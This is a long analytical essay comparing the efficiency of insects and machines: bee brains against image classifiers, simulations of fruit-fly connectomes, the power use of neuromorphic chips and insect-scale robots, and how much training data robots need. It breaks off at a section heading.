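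The machine was a neural network published by Lee and colleagues in 2019. It sees one labelled example from each of five categories and then sorts new images of 32 by 32 pixels into those categories. Its accuracy was 72.8%, the lowest on a public list of such models, which made it the closest match to the bees. (Four choices are easier than five. The bees' 60% would be about 55% with five choices, but two of their categories were flowers that looked much alike.)

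To estimate the computation per choice, guicost counted only the mushroom bodies, which contain about a third of a bee's neurons. That leaves about 4 billion FLOP/s. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how long a choice took, but about ten bees made two visits each in ten minutes, or one visit every 30 seconds. From this, guicost "somewhat arbitrarily" assumed that the choice itself took five seconds, which comes to 20 billion FLOP.

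guicost estimated the classifier's computation by scaling down the known figure for a related network to account for fewer layers and smaller images, which gave about 20 million FLOP per image. The bee therefore used about 1,000 times more computation than the machine and was somewhat less accurate.

### How much of the factor of 1,000 survives

Most of the known biases in this comparison make the bee look less efficient than it is. During those five seconds, its brain is also detecting movement, judging depth and controlling flight, while the classifier only has to classify images. Comparing human vision with image classifiers, Carlsmith considered it possible that 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex does the classifying. If the same share of the mushroom bodies did the classifying in the maze, the factor of 1,000 would fall to between 3 and 100.

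Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in the comments under the post. Shah argued that a machine built for one task should beat an animal that evolved to do many, and that bees can probably cope with a much wider variety of images than the classifier can. Bees might also recognize the right picture more often than they land on it, Shah added, because a bee sometimes wants to do something else.

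Brains can also be very inefficient at tasks they didn't evolve to do. guicost estimates that a person adding two six-digit numbers uses roughly two quadrillion times as much computation as a computer, which needs one FLOP. Sorting photographs of flowers is more natural for a bee than addition is for a human, but bees didn't evolve to do it in a maze.

The estimate of the machine's computation may also be too low, because scaling by layers and pixels ignores the width of the layers. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic. A direct count from the published design would probably be more accurate, as guicost acknowledges.

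Another commenter objected that the comparison leaves out training, which takes most of the computation. Carlsmith cites a larger image classifier that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. If the small classifier had the same ratio, its training would have taken 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Spread over a million images, that is 20 billion FLOP each, the same as the bee's choice, so the classifier would use less computation than the bee only if it sorted more than about a million images. In three days, a bee's whole brain, at 13 billion FLOP/s, does only about a sixth as much computation as that training.

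The bees also needed far less practice. They learned the matching rule from about 80 rewards and extended it to whole categories without any training in classification, whereas models like the classifier need orders of magnitude more example tasks before they can handle a new one. Some of this difference may come from what bees already know about flowers and landscapes. But a machine can use less computation per choice than a bee while needing far more experience, so there is no single "efficiency gap" even for this one task.

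### What the comparison did to a forecast

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model used the human brain's computation as a guide to how much a machine would need. Its central estimate for a transformative AI system, one capable enough to reshape the economy, was 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If machines need 1,000 times less computation than bees for the same job, perhaps they also need 1,000 times less than humans. When guicost applied that reduction to the model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035.

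The post advised moving only to 2045, because the factor was so uncertain. Shah reached roughly the same date by a different argument. Shah reasoned that most of the bee's handicap comes from how narrow the classifier's job is, and that a transformative system would need to be much more general. Shah therefore cut the factor from 1,000 to 20, calling this a wild guess.

Forecasters now have far better evidence than a model from 2020, so these dates matter less than the direction in which they moved. This comparison of computation per choice points against P1, the premise that machines are far less efficient than animals, and taking the comparison seriously moved the forecast earlier. But it covers seeing and choosing, and very little of the control of a moving body.

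### Where the figure of 10 trillion comes from

Popular articles often give a much larger number for the bee. In the TechSpot article *Small brains, big compute*, Pezzone reports that a honeybee performs an estimated 10 trillion operations per second on 10 microwatts to 10 milliwatts. An Intel desktop processor would need at least 10 watts for the same work, so Pezzone concludes that the bee uses a million times less power. The article gives no source for the estimate. It is about InsectNeuroNano, an EU-funded project that aims to put the bee's navigation system on a chip. Cassauwers (2026) also describes the project.

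Sejnowski and Churchland (1993) wrote in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* that a bee's brain performs about 10 teraflops, or 10 trillion FLOP/s, and uses less than 10 microwatts. They called the first figure "a rough and conservative estimate" and gave no derivation. Parts of their chapter come from their October 1992 article in the magazine *Byte*, so the estimate may be slightly older. They argued for building chips that work like neurons and said such chips might one day control tomato-picking robots. They used the bee as proof that small, energy-efficient and powerful computers were possible.

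Even with the highest values for both synapses and neurons, Carlsmith's formula gives only about a ninth of the 1993 figure of 10 trillion FLOP per second. Spread over a billion synapses, the 1993 figure comes to 10,000 FLOP per synapse per second, whereas Carlsmith's highest value is 100.

Whether a larger estimate favors the bee depends on what one divides it by. The table shows the maze calculation repeated with both figures, and each figure divided by the 3 milliwatts assumed earlier for an insect's brain.

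| Assumed computation of the bee's brain | FLOP per choice in the maze | Compared with the classifier | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion FLOP/s | 20 billion | 1,000 times more | 4 trillion |
| 10 trillion FLOP/s | 17 trillion | 800,000 times more | 3,300 trillion |

Pezzone's Intel processor manages about 1 trillion operations per joule. With the low figure the bee's brain is about four times better than that, and with the high figure it is 3,300 times better. But the high figure also makes the bee 800 times more wasteful per choice, since it now needs all those extra operations to do the same thing. The energy that the bee actually spends on a choice is the same in both rows. So a claim that bees compute a million times more efficiently than chips depends largely on how much arithmetic someone has decided to credit them with. (Pezzone's million also uses the lowest power in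 the quoted range. At 10 milliwatts it becomes a thousand.)

### What it costs to run a whole fly

Simulating an entire insect nervous system gives a more direct idea of the computation required. This has become possible for the fruit fly because biologists have mapped the connections of its whole brain and nerve cord, roughly its spinal cord. Two such maps, called connectomes, now exist for adult flies: BANC, from a female, and MaleCNS, from a male.

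Most of these simulations use a simple model neuron that Shiu and colleagues applied to the fly brain in 2024. Its voltage v and its incoming signal g change according to

20 ms × dv/dt = v₀ − v + g and 5 ms × dg/dt = −g.

Without input, the voltage leaks back to a resting level v₀ of −52 millivolts. If input pushes it above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each arriving spike raises g if the sending neuron is excitatory and lowers it if inhibitory, in proportion to the number of synapses the spike comes through. A single spike can make the next neuron fire on its own only if it arrives through roughly 160 or more synapses.

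Ye (2026) reports in *FPGAFly* that ordinary simulation software runs models of the fly brain 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time. An earlier team spread a fly brain of about 140,000 neurons over 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which imitate neurons in hardware. Ye fitted the whole male nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, onto one low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure. Running at only 80 megahertz, the chip simulated each 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average over 2,000 tests, and never took longer than 93. It fell behind real time only under unusually heavy input, such as a continuous all-white image.

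The main obstacle was memory, not arithmetic. The state of all the neurons took up 6.83 megabits, but the chip's block memory holds only 6.27. Keeping the state in external memory would have required moving about 17 gigabytes per second, nearly seven times what the connection could carry. Ye solved this by packing each neuron's state into 24 bits instead of 41. Ye also saved memory by storing one record per spike, instead of one for each of the up to 11,200 connections that a spike travels along.

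Ye's design also offers a check on Carlsmith's formula. MaleCNS contains about 124 million synapses, so the middle values give about 2 billion FLOP/s for the fly. Ye updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and each update takes about seven additions and multiplications. That comes to about 12 billion operations per second before counting any synapses, six times the formula's total but well within its range. (These are operations on whole numbers, which are simpler than FLOP.)

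Even with a complete map of the fly's nervous system, the biological inputs to the formula are still somewhat uncertain. BANC has 42 million synapses, a third as many as MaleCNS, and much of that difference may come from how the two teams detected them. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports about 199,000 neurons in the fly's brain alone, more than either connectome has for the brain and nerve cord together.

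To test the chip, Ye showed the simulated fly handwritten digits and trained a simple readout on the activity of 554 neurons. The readout identified 87% of the digits correctly. The larger of Bee-Nav's two networks is far smaller than the simulated fly brain, but it got 96% on a similar test. As with the bee in the maze, a whole nervous system is an inefficient way to do one narrow task, particularly if nobody has trained it for that task.

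### What the simulated flies can do

The simulated flies that move best don't rely on the connectome. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a whole-body physics model by Vaxenburg and colleagues, which simulates air resistance and a fly with 67 body segments, realistic joints and sticky feet. An artificial neural network, trained partly by imitating recorded flies, makes the simulated fly walk, fly and turn sharply. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a later model that builds the fly's connectome into the controller.

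Once a controller has learned from data, however, it is hard to tell what the wiring contributed. When another group connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, the body still walked like a fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained nothing in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They ran BANC with the published neuron settings inside a simulated body, and used fixed rules to turn smells into nerve signals and nerve signals into leg movements.

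Their fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, many of them behind walls. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, it reached 18%. When they switched off its senses and replayed the original fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, it reached 2%. These results looked like strong evidence that the wiring enabled the fly to navigate.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and found that the navigation came from one of the fixed rules, which compared the smell on the left and right and turned the fly accordingly. The simulated brain supplied only one number, which set whether and how strongly the fly approached the smell. With the rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the number held constant, the shuffled brain found as many sources as the intact one, and so did a brain without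 its smell-learning circuits. The rebuilt fly reached 71% of the sources, fewer than the original. But Minnick and colleagues had also restored navigation in damaged brains by holding the same number constant, and they accept that their results don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

The brain's one number could still change with experience. Minnick and colleagues weakened certain synapses whenever a smell coincided with a simulated punishment signal, and afterwards none of 20 flies reached the source. In the unmodified network, though, punishment without the smell had almost the same effect. About two thirds of the cells that should respond selectively to smells fired constantly, whereas only 5 to 10% respond to a given smell in a real fly. The researchers fixed this by reducing one class of connection to 15% of its original strength, and the flies then learned to avoid the smell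 only when it coincided with punishment.

Other behaviours did come from the wiring. In Muñoz Arias's own simulations of both connectomes, sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis, and its legs resisted a push. The leg reflex persisted after 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles, including replacing them with electric motors. In the male connectome, an approaching dark disc also triggered the neurons that signal take-off.

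Neither fly could stand or walk on six legs. On the ground they tipped over, and in free flight they tilted past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. To get them walking and flying, Muñoz Arias had to add an engineered walking controller and Vaxenburg and colleagues' trained flight network for the simulated brain to steer.

Part of the trouble may be that a connectome omits things a working nervous system needs. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength, and it leaves out the chemicals that change how circuits behave and most of the direct electrical links between neurons. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron until they added such a link by hand. Muñoz Arias also suspects the body model, which damps rotation faster than a real fly's body does. A faster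 computer wouldn't fix these problems. Ye's cheap chip already runs the male fly's nervous system in real time, but the same wiring can't make a simulated fly walk.

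## How large is the energy gap, and when does it limit a robot?

Published figures for the power an insect's brain uses range from under 10 microwatts to about 10 milliwatts, a factor of 1,000, so the size of the energy gap is uncertain by the same factor. Most of these figures don't come from measurements, even though biologists can measure how much fuel a brain burns, which should make its power use easier to determine than its computation.

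### How much power an insect's brain uses

The low figure comes from Sejnowski and Churchland in 1993. De Croon and colleagues mention a "few milliwatts" in passing in a review, and the upper limit of a hundredth of a watt comes from an interview. None of these sources describes an experiment.

Biologists can measure a brain's energy use by dissecting it and recording how fast it consumes oxygen. Kern and Wegener, in *Age affects the metabolic rate of insect brain*, measured blowfly brains this way and found that oxygen uptake rises steadily, then drops around the middle of the fly's life. Tait, Chicco and Naug (2024), in *Brain energy metabolism*, used the method on 51 honeybees to compare brain metabolism in fast and slow learners. They kept the fresh brains at 37 °C, made the cell membranes leaky, and supplied the mitochondria with fuel until respiration reached its maximum. This measures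 maximum capacity, so a brain inside a living bee may use much less energy.

Tait and colleagues expressed oxygen use in picomoles per milligram per second, which can be converted to watts. Burning fuel with one mole of oxygen releases about 450,000 joules, so one picomole per second supplies about 0.45 microwatts. A bee's brain weighs roughly a milligram. It would need about 22 picomoles of oxygen per second to run at 10 microwatts, or about 6,700 to run at 3 milliwatts.

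Comparison with the human brain makes tens or hundreds of microwatts seem more plausible for a bee's brain than 3 milliwatts. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so each milligram uses about 14 microwatts, or 32 picomoles of oxygen per second. Smaller brains tend to use more power per milligram, and Tait and colleagues found this pattern even among their bees. But at 3 milliwatts, a bee's brain would use about 200 times more per milligram than a human's, which is hard to believe. The ratio of 2,500 between the power used by the TX2 graphics processor and by an insect's brain is based on 3 milliwatts, and at 100 microwatts it would be 75,000.

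### How much power a robot's processor uses

In 2022, de Croon and colleagues listed a microcontroller at about 0.4 watts and a fast desktop processor at 105 watts, alongside the 7.5-watt TX2. Figures for machines vary too. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026), a review of research on drones under 50 grams, lists a microcontroller with the same speed and memory at 0.1 watts. Newer graphics processors for robots don't necessarily draw less than the TX2. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, which flew on a research drone in 2026, has a 10-watt power-saving mode and a 25-watt fast mode.

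Anders Mikkelsen of Lund University, who coordinates the InsectNeuroNano chip project, told Cassauwers that a lightweight chip easily uses more than 7 watts, while a bee's brain uses less than a hundredth of a watt. That is a ratio of at least 700, but it compares a general-purpose computer with a specialized brain. The project's own chip will only work out its position, using its speed and a light sensor. The team has a first prototype in the laboratory, and Mikkelsen expects the technology to reach real use in around ten years.

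Other single-purpose chips already come close to the bee's brain in power use. Navion, which Zango and Lan describe, tracks a drone's own motion from camera images and inertial sensors. It uses at most 24 milliwatts, and about 2 milliwatts at ordinary frame rates. The bee's brain uses a few milliwatts or less, but does much more than track motion.

Programmable chips have also improved quickly. DroNet, a neural network that steers a drone and estimates its risk of collision, originally needed processors that drew tens of watts. A later version processed 6 to 18 images per second on the GAP8 chip, using 64 to 272 milliwatts. Its developers cut power roughly a hundredfold by using less precise numbers and spreading the work over eight small cores. The network needed extra training on low-resolution images, and the drone flew safely only up to 1.5 metres per second. Still, a hundredfold reduction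 for one task counts against P2, the premise that the gap closes slowly.

### How neuromorphic hardware saves energy

Neuromorphic hardware consists of sensors and chips that, like neurons, send brief signals only when something changes. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. If a robot stands still in front of a wall, its event camera sends almost nothing, while an ordinary camera keeps sending every pixel of every frame.

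The signals go to a spiking neural network, whose simulated neurons work much like those in the fly simulations. A neuron that receives no spikes requires little computation. Spikes also simplify the arithmetic. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight and adds the result to a total. A spike is all or nothing, so the receiving neuron only adds the weight.

*Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (Jiang, Zhou and Fang, 2026) estimates how much energy a spiking network would save in a small drone's vision system. It assumes that a multiplication with an addition takes 4.6 picojoules and an addition alone takes 0.9. On those assumptions, the ordinary network uses 2.6 millijoules for the 563 million operations it needs per image, and the spiking version uses 0.5 millijoules.

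The spiking network needs almost exactly as many operations as the ordinary one, so the estimated fivefold energy saving comes entirely from using less energy per operation. The estimate leaves out the energy used to move data in and out of memory, which can exceed the energy used for the arithmetic.

### Neuromorphic chips on real robots

In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023), Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues flew a one-kilogram quadrotor with an event camera pointing at a flat floor. A network of 28,800 neurons on Intel's Loihi chip estimated how the floor was moving in the four corners of the image and converted this into thrust and tilt commands about 200 times per second. The drone could hover, land and fly sideways, but at higher speeds it fell short of its target unless a conventional controller replaced the network's last layer.

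Each run of the vision network took at most 27 microjoules on Loihi, compared with 75,000 to 86,000 on a Jetson Nano, a small graphics computer. The Jetson used about 3,000 times as much energy, but it was a weak baseline because it had to simulate the spiking network in software. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary network would have run more efficiently on the Jetson.

These figures also count only the power above idle. The Loihi test board drew about 0.94 watts while idle, and running the network added 7 to 12 milliwatts. Dividing each device's total power by its speed gives about 3.5 millijoules per run for Loihi and 160 for the Jetson, a ratio of 46. (This is a little harsh on Loihi, because the test board held 32 chips and the drone carried two.)

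*A compact neuromorphic system for ultra-energy-efficient, on-device robot localization* (Hines, Milford and Fischer, 2024) describes a test of LENS, which combines an event camera and a neuromorphic processor on a single chip, on a six-legged robot. The robot walks a route once to learn it. On the second walk, a network of 375 neurons matches a 10-by-10-pixel image to the closest stored place.

LENS used 2.7 milliwatts on average. A simple method that compares images pixel by pixel needed about 31 milliwatts on a Jetson Nano and about 540 on a desktop processor, again not counting idle power. Indoors, LENS's first guess was right 64% of the time, against 36% for the simple method. The gap was smaller outdoors, at 33% against 29%, and on recordings from an eight-kilometre drive, at 88% against 81%.

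A Jetson Nano also controlled the robot's legs. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues measured that such a computer draws about a watt when idle. Moving place recognition to the LENS chip would therefore save only about 3% of the computer's total power. The robot would save a large share only if it could do without the Jetson altogether.

Jiang and colleagues' drone had a harder task than either of these robots, because it had to fly past obstacles to a target. It succeeded in seven of ten indoor trials and nine of ten outdoors. Loihi ran only the network that chose the path, and it was connected to a separate computer that communicated wirelessly with the drone. The vision network ran on a Jetson Orin NX aboard the drone, so its fivefold saving is only theoretical.

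Each choice of path took 0.81 millijoules on Loihi. An ordinary network doing the same job on the Jetson Orin NX took 3.0 millijoules in the power-saving mode and 6.6 in the fast mode. Loihi's advantage falls from a factor of thousands to a factor of between four and eight against this much fairer baseline. At 172 decisions per second, Loihi's rate, it saves 0.38 watts over the power-saving mode, and the drone still has to carry the Jetson.

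For standard small drones, Zango and Lan conclude that spiking networks' need for special hardware or emulation "often outweighs the efficiency gains" over well-optimized conventional controllers. This conclusion is about keeping the drone stable, which takes little computation. They also describe a spiking network that stabilized a drone while running on an ordinary microcontroller, with a tracking error of 3.0 degrees, compared with 2.7 for the conventional controller it imitated. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of spikes without a special chip.

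### The brain's share and the body's

What a more efficient processor is worth depends on how much power the rest of the robot uses. If a battery holds E joules, the body draws P watts and the computer draws C watts, then

running time = E / (P + C), and the share of running time lost to the computer = C / (P + C).

A hypothetical drone that needs 200 watts to fly and carries a 10-watt computer loses 10/210 of its flight time to its computer, or about 5%. A hypothetical insect-sized flyer that needs 0.1 watts to fly and carries a 0.4-watt chip loses 0.4/0.5, or 80%. If their computers used no energy, the large drone would fly 5% longer and the small one five times as long.

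Real drones of around 30 grams are closer to the first case. According to Zango and Lan, they use 7 to 10 watts, 95 to 96% of it for the motors. Even so, adding a 4.4-gram computing board to the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor popular with researchers, cuts its flight time from about 440 seconds to 340. The board raises electrical consumption by only about 1.5%, so most of the lost flight time must come from the board's weight.

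A rough calculation supports this. With the same propellers, the power needed to hover grows with weight to the power of 1.5. The board makes the drone 16% heavier, so hovering takes about 25% more power, which alone shortens the flight by 20%. A chip that used half the energy but weighed the same would hardly lengthen the flight.

Robots on the ground don't need power to stay in the air, so their computers can take a larger share of the energy they use. Science News' *A new ‘eye’ may radically change how robots see* reports that a mobile robot can use up to a third of its battery working out its location. A system like LENS could therefore matter much more for a slow walking robot than for a drone.

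Animals owe their endurance more to their fuel than to their muscles' efficiency. De Croon and colleagues consider electric motors far more efficient than muscle, but sugar stores about 16 million joules per kilogram, while a good lithium battery stores about 0.9 million. Even if muscle wasted 80% of the sugar's energy and a motor wasted none of the battery's, a kilogram of sugar would provide over three times as much mechanical energy as a kilogram of battery. A bee can also refuel from flowers while it forages.

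### Flying robots the size of insects

A robot can already fly much like an insect when most of the equipment it needs is kept off board. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2025) describes a 750-milligram robot that beats its wings 330 times per second. It did ten flips in 11 seconds and reached almost 2 metres per second. Six cameras tracked its position, a computer on the ground controlled it, and a wire supplied its power.

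*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot with onboard sensors that measure its rotation, acceleration and height, and the optic flow below it. A person with a joystick guided it around plants and onto a sunflower, a 1.2-metre trip that took 30 seconds, while an automatic controller kept it stable. In most of the test flights, a desktop computer did the calculations. The team also built a board with a 7-milligram processor that can do them on the robot, but the robot still gets its power through a wire.

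| Robot | Weight | Power | Sensors | Control computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie quadrotor | 27 g | On board, about 7 minutes | On board | On board |
| Sunflower-landing robot (2026) | 1.29 g | Off board | On board | On board or off board |
| Acrobatic robot (2025) | 0.75 g | Off board | Off board | Off board |

The sunflower robot's artificial muscles use 2.04 watts to hover, and its electronics use up to 0.12 watts, or about 6% of the total. That share is similar to the computer's share on the invented 200-watt drone. It is so small because the robot's body is so inefficient. The muscles use about 1.6 watts per gram of robot, compared with roughly 0.3 for a 27-gram quadrotor. If better actuators cut the body's power use to a twentieth, the same electronics would take more than half of the total, and making them more efficient would then save a substantial share of the robot's energy.

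For now the bigger obstacle is the battery. The robot generates lift equal to 1.9 times its weight, or about 2.45 grams. Hsiao and colleagues put the minimum lift for accurate flight at 1.3 times the weight, so the robot with its battery and electronics can't weigh more than about 1.9 grams. That leaves only about 0.6 grams for the battery and electronics. Other teams have avoided batteries by powering insect-scale robots with lasers or bright lamps, but only for short flights.

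Crawling, rolling and swimming take much less power. A 130-milligram robot on wheels, described in *An Insect-scale Self-sufficient Rolling Microrobot* (2019), uses 2.5 milliwatts on average, about a thousandth of what the sunflower robot needs. Even so, its onboard supercapacitor powers it for only eight seconds, in which it rolls about 22 centimetres.

The robots in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (2025) move on about 60 nanowatts and run their own programs. Having so little power limits their memory, because the manufacturing methods that pack memory densely also produce circuits that leak too much current. The designers saved memory by turning whole actions, such as sensing the environment or moving for a set number of cycles, into single instructions.

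### At which sizes and durations energy is the limit

Computing energy rarely limits the flight time of a drone that weighs a kilogram or more and flies for less than an hour. Flight time depends mainly on the motors and battery. Adding a 10-watt processor shortens the flight by a minute or two, so a computer closer to a bee's brain in efficiency wouldn't lengthen it much.

At around 30 grams, energy and weight together restrict what a robot can compute. Zango and Lan put the budget for sensing, computing and control at 100 to 300 milliwatts, which is too little for a Jetson but enough for a small neural network that avoids obstacles. At around one gram, a robot can carry the electronics it needs to stay stable but still depends on a wire, a laser or a lamp for power.

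Over long periods, the computer's energy use can matter even in a large robot, particularly one that mostly sits still. To watch a place for 30 days without recharging, a robot with a 10-watt computer would need 7.2 kilowatt-hours for the computer alone, or about 29 kilograms of batteries at 250 watt-hours per kilogram. At the 2.7 milliwatts that LENS uses, the computer would need only 8 grams. But if the 10-watt computer were off 99% of the time and woke only when a low-power sensor detected movement, it would need about 290 grams, plus a little for the sensor.

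## How much experience do animals and robots need to learn a skill?

The bees in the maze learned a matching rule from about 80 rewards. Companies that build general-purpose robots train them on at least tens of thousands of hours of recorded movement. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the field needs vastly more.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) compares the amount of training data for robots with that for large vision-language models, which are chatbots that can also interpret pictures. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train such a model. The largest set of robot recordings reported at the time, which combined video with the positions of all the robot's motors, contained about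 one year of data. At that pace, Goldberg wrote, collecting a ChatGPT-sized set of robot data would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg doesn't give the conversion behind the 100,000-year estimate, but it's possible to work backwards. In 100,000 years, or about 880 million hours, someone reading 250 words per minute without sleeping would get through 13 trillion words. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at 1.3 tokens per word this makes 17 trillion tokens. The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). Text alone is therefore enough to produce the estimate, and Goldberg mentioned only text when explaining it in The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

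The reading time depends heavily on which text one counts. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, estimates that reading a few trillion tokens would take 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years around the clock. Potter cites an estimate that 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, which would take about 1.75 million years to read at 250 words per minute.

### How big the robot data sets are

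Goldberg's one year is close to the 10,000 hours of robot data used to train Physical Intelligence's π0 model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, reports 20,000 hours for a later system, LingBot-VLA. The largest data sets now come from people. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, and they cite the company Dyna Robotics as having used a million hours. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours from hand-held devices that work without a robot. The company Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours from people wearing low-cost sensors.

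| Data set | Whose movements | Hours | How many times larger 880 million hours is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, robot part | Robots in homes | 7,200 | 120,000 |
| π0 | Robots | 10,000 | 88,000 |
| Open-HumanWAM, robot part | Robots | 14,600 | 60,000 |
| LingBot-VLA | Robots | 20,000 | 44,000 |
| Open-HumanWAM, human part | People | 50,000 | 18,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, hand-held part | People | 100,000 | 8,800 |
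| GEN-1 | People | 500,000 | 1,800 |
| Dyna-2 | People | 1,000,000 | 880 |

Larger collections of robot data exist. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI said it had collected more than 100,000 hours in a single year. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data, or about 190,000 hours, while sorting 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year record in the same editorial by Goldberg, who presumably left out the Ambi data because it covers so few kinds of task.

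Variety seems to matter at least as much as volume. Ma and colleagues found that adding hours of data improved their robots faster when the new hours also covered new tasks and places. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* also reports that quality and diversity matter more than volume. A data set of 880 million hours could therefore still be poor if it lacked variety.

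### Is an hour of text worth an hour of movement?

The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that a robot would need 70,000 robot-years to collect as much data as the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2. A frame of video adds less information than a token of text, because one frame of a robot folding a towel looks much like the next, so the post counts each frame as one useful token. At ten frames per second, 2 trillion tokens would take about 6,300 years of continuous recording. The post multiplies this by ten to allow for downtime and wasted recordings, then rounds up. But a model usually encodes an image as hundreds of tokens, and if even 100 of them were useful, the estimate would fall to 700 robot-years.

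The comparison reverses when experience is measured in bytes instead of hours. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. LeCun assumed 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying ten bytes per second. That makes about 10¹⁵ bytes, compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text for the models. In hours, however, the child's experience is 55,000 times smaller than Goldberg's 880 million hours. Much of what reaches the eye is as repetitive as robot video, so the byte count probably overstates the child's experience.

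Hours of text can't be compared with hours of movement to work out how much practice a robot needs. The 880 million hours of text would fill about 1,250 human lifetimes of 80 years, yet people learn to talk in a few years. The figure measures how much text language models consume, and Goldberg's argument depends on robots learning just as inefficiently. Goldberg expects them to need even more data, because movement is more complex than language. That could be right, but converting the text into years doesn't show it.

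The child is the better yardstick for measuring the efficiency gap. Open-HumanWAM's 50,000 hours are already three times a four-year-old's waking life, and Dyna's million hours are about 60 times as much. No robot can do everything a four-year-old can with its hands. (The child also feels what it touches and chooses what to try next, while a model trained on recordings only sees what somebody else did.)

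To find out how much more data would help, researchers train the same model on different amounts. *HumanScale* (2026) pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person human video, then trained them further on robot data and measured their errors in predicting a robot's movements. The error followed

L = a − b ln D,

where D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Doubling D always lowers the error by the same amount, b × ln 2, so going from 2,500 to 5,000 hours helps as much as going from 100 to 200. *EgoScale* (2026) found the same pattern up to 20,000 hours, and Ma and colleagues found a similar one for success rates up to 50,000. It would take about 14 more doublings to get from there to 880 million hours. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far, but nothing in it makes 880 million hours a threshold.

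### Does evolution count as training?

Newborn animals aren't blank slates, which complicates any count of their experience. One argument for ignoring evolution is that the genome is too small to store a trained brain. To list every connection in a brain, one has to name the target of each synapse, which takes

bits = synapses × log₂(neurons).

Specifying the wiring of a human brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, takes about 37 bits per synapse, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it holds 6 billion bits, about 1/600,000 of what is needed. This shortfall, the genome bottleneck, is much milder for a honeybee. Its brain has a million neurons and a billion synapses, so its wiring takes 20 billion bits to specify. Its genome of roughly 250 million letters holds half a billion bits, 1/40 of what is needed.

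The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that much animal behavior is inborn. A genome doesn't have to list the connections between neurons if it can store rules for making them. One rule, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type", can set up millions of synapses. Zador points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Some closely related species of mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs the burrows of its own species. Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity helps explain why inborn circuits work so well, since it can only hold general rules for building them.

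The fly simulations offer some support, because untrained wiring alone produced a few reflexes. But that wiring came from adult flies, so experience could have shaped some of it.

Evolution should count as part of an animal's experience, but how much it adds depends on whether we measure trials or information. Every ancestor's life was a trial, so the number of trials is enormous. But those lives affect today's animal mainly through its genome, which holds relatively little information. A bee's genome holds about 60 megabytes, which also have to cover how to build the bee's body. By comparison, a robot model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, the size of one of Generalist's GEN-0 models, takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

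Robots also have something like an inheritance, because developers pretrain a model on a large, varied data set before training it briefly on a particular robot and task. A sensible comparison counts both evolution and pretraining or leaves both out. Leaving both out makes the gap look much smaller. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each new task, and then succeeded 99% of the time on several simple ones. In one case, Dyna Robotics used 13 minutes of data to teach a pair of robot hands to twist open a bottle cap.

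In some tests, GEN-1 matched the older GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. A reduction like that narrows the efficiency gap and counts against P2, the premise that the gap closes slowly. Collecting more data, even a million hours of it, doesn't narrow the gap, but it may be all a company needs to give its robots a new capability.

### Four substitutes for robot experience

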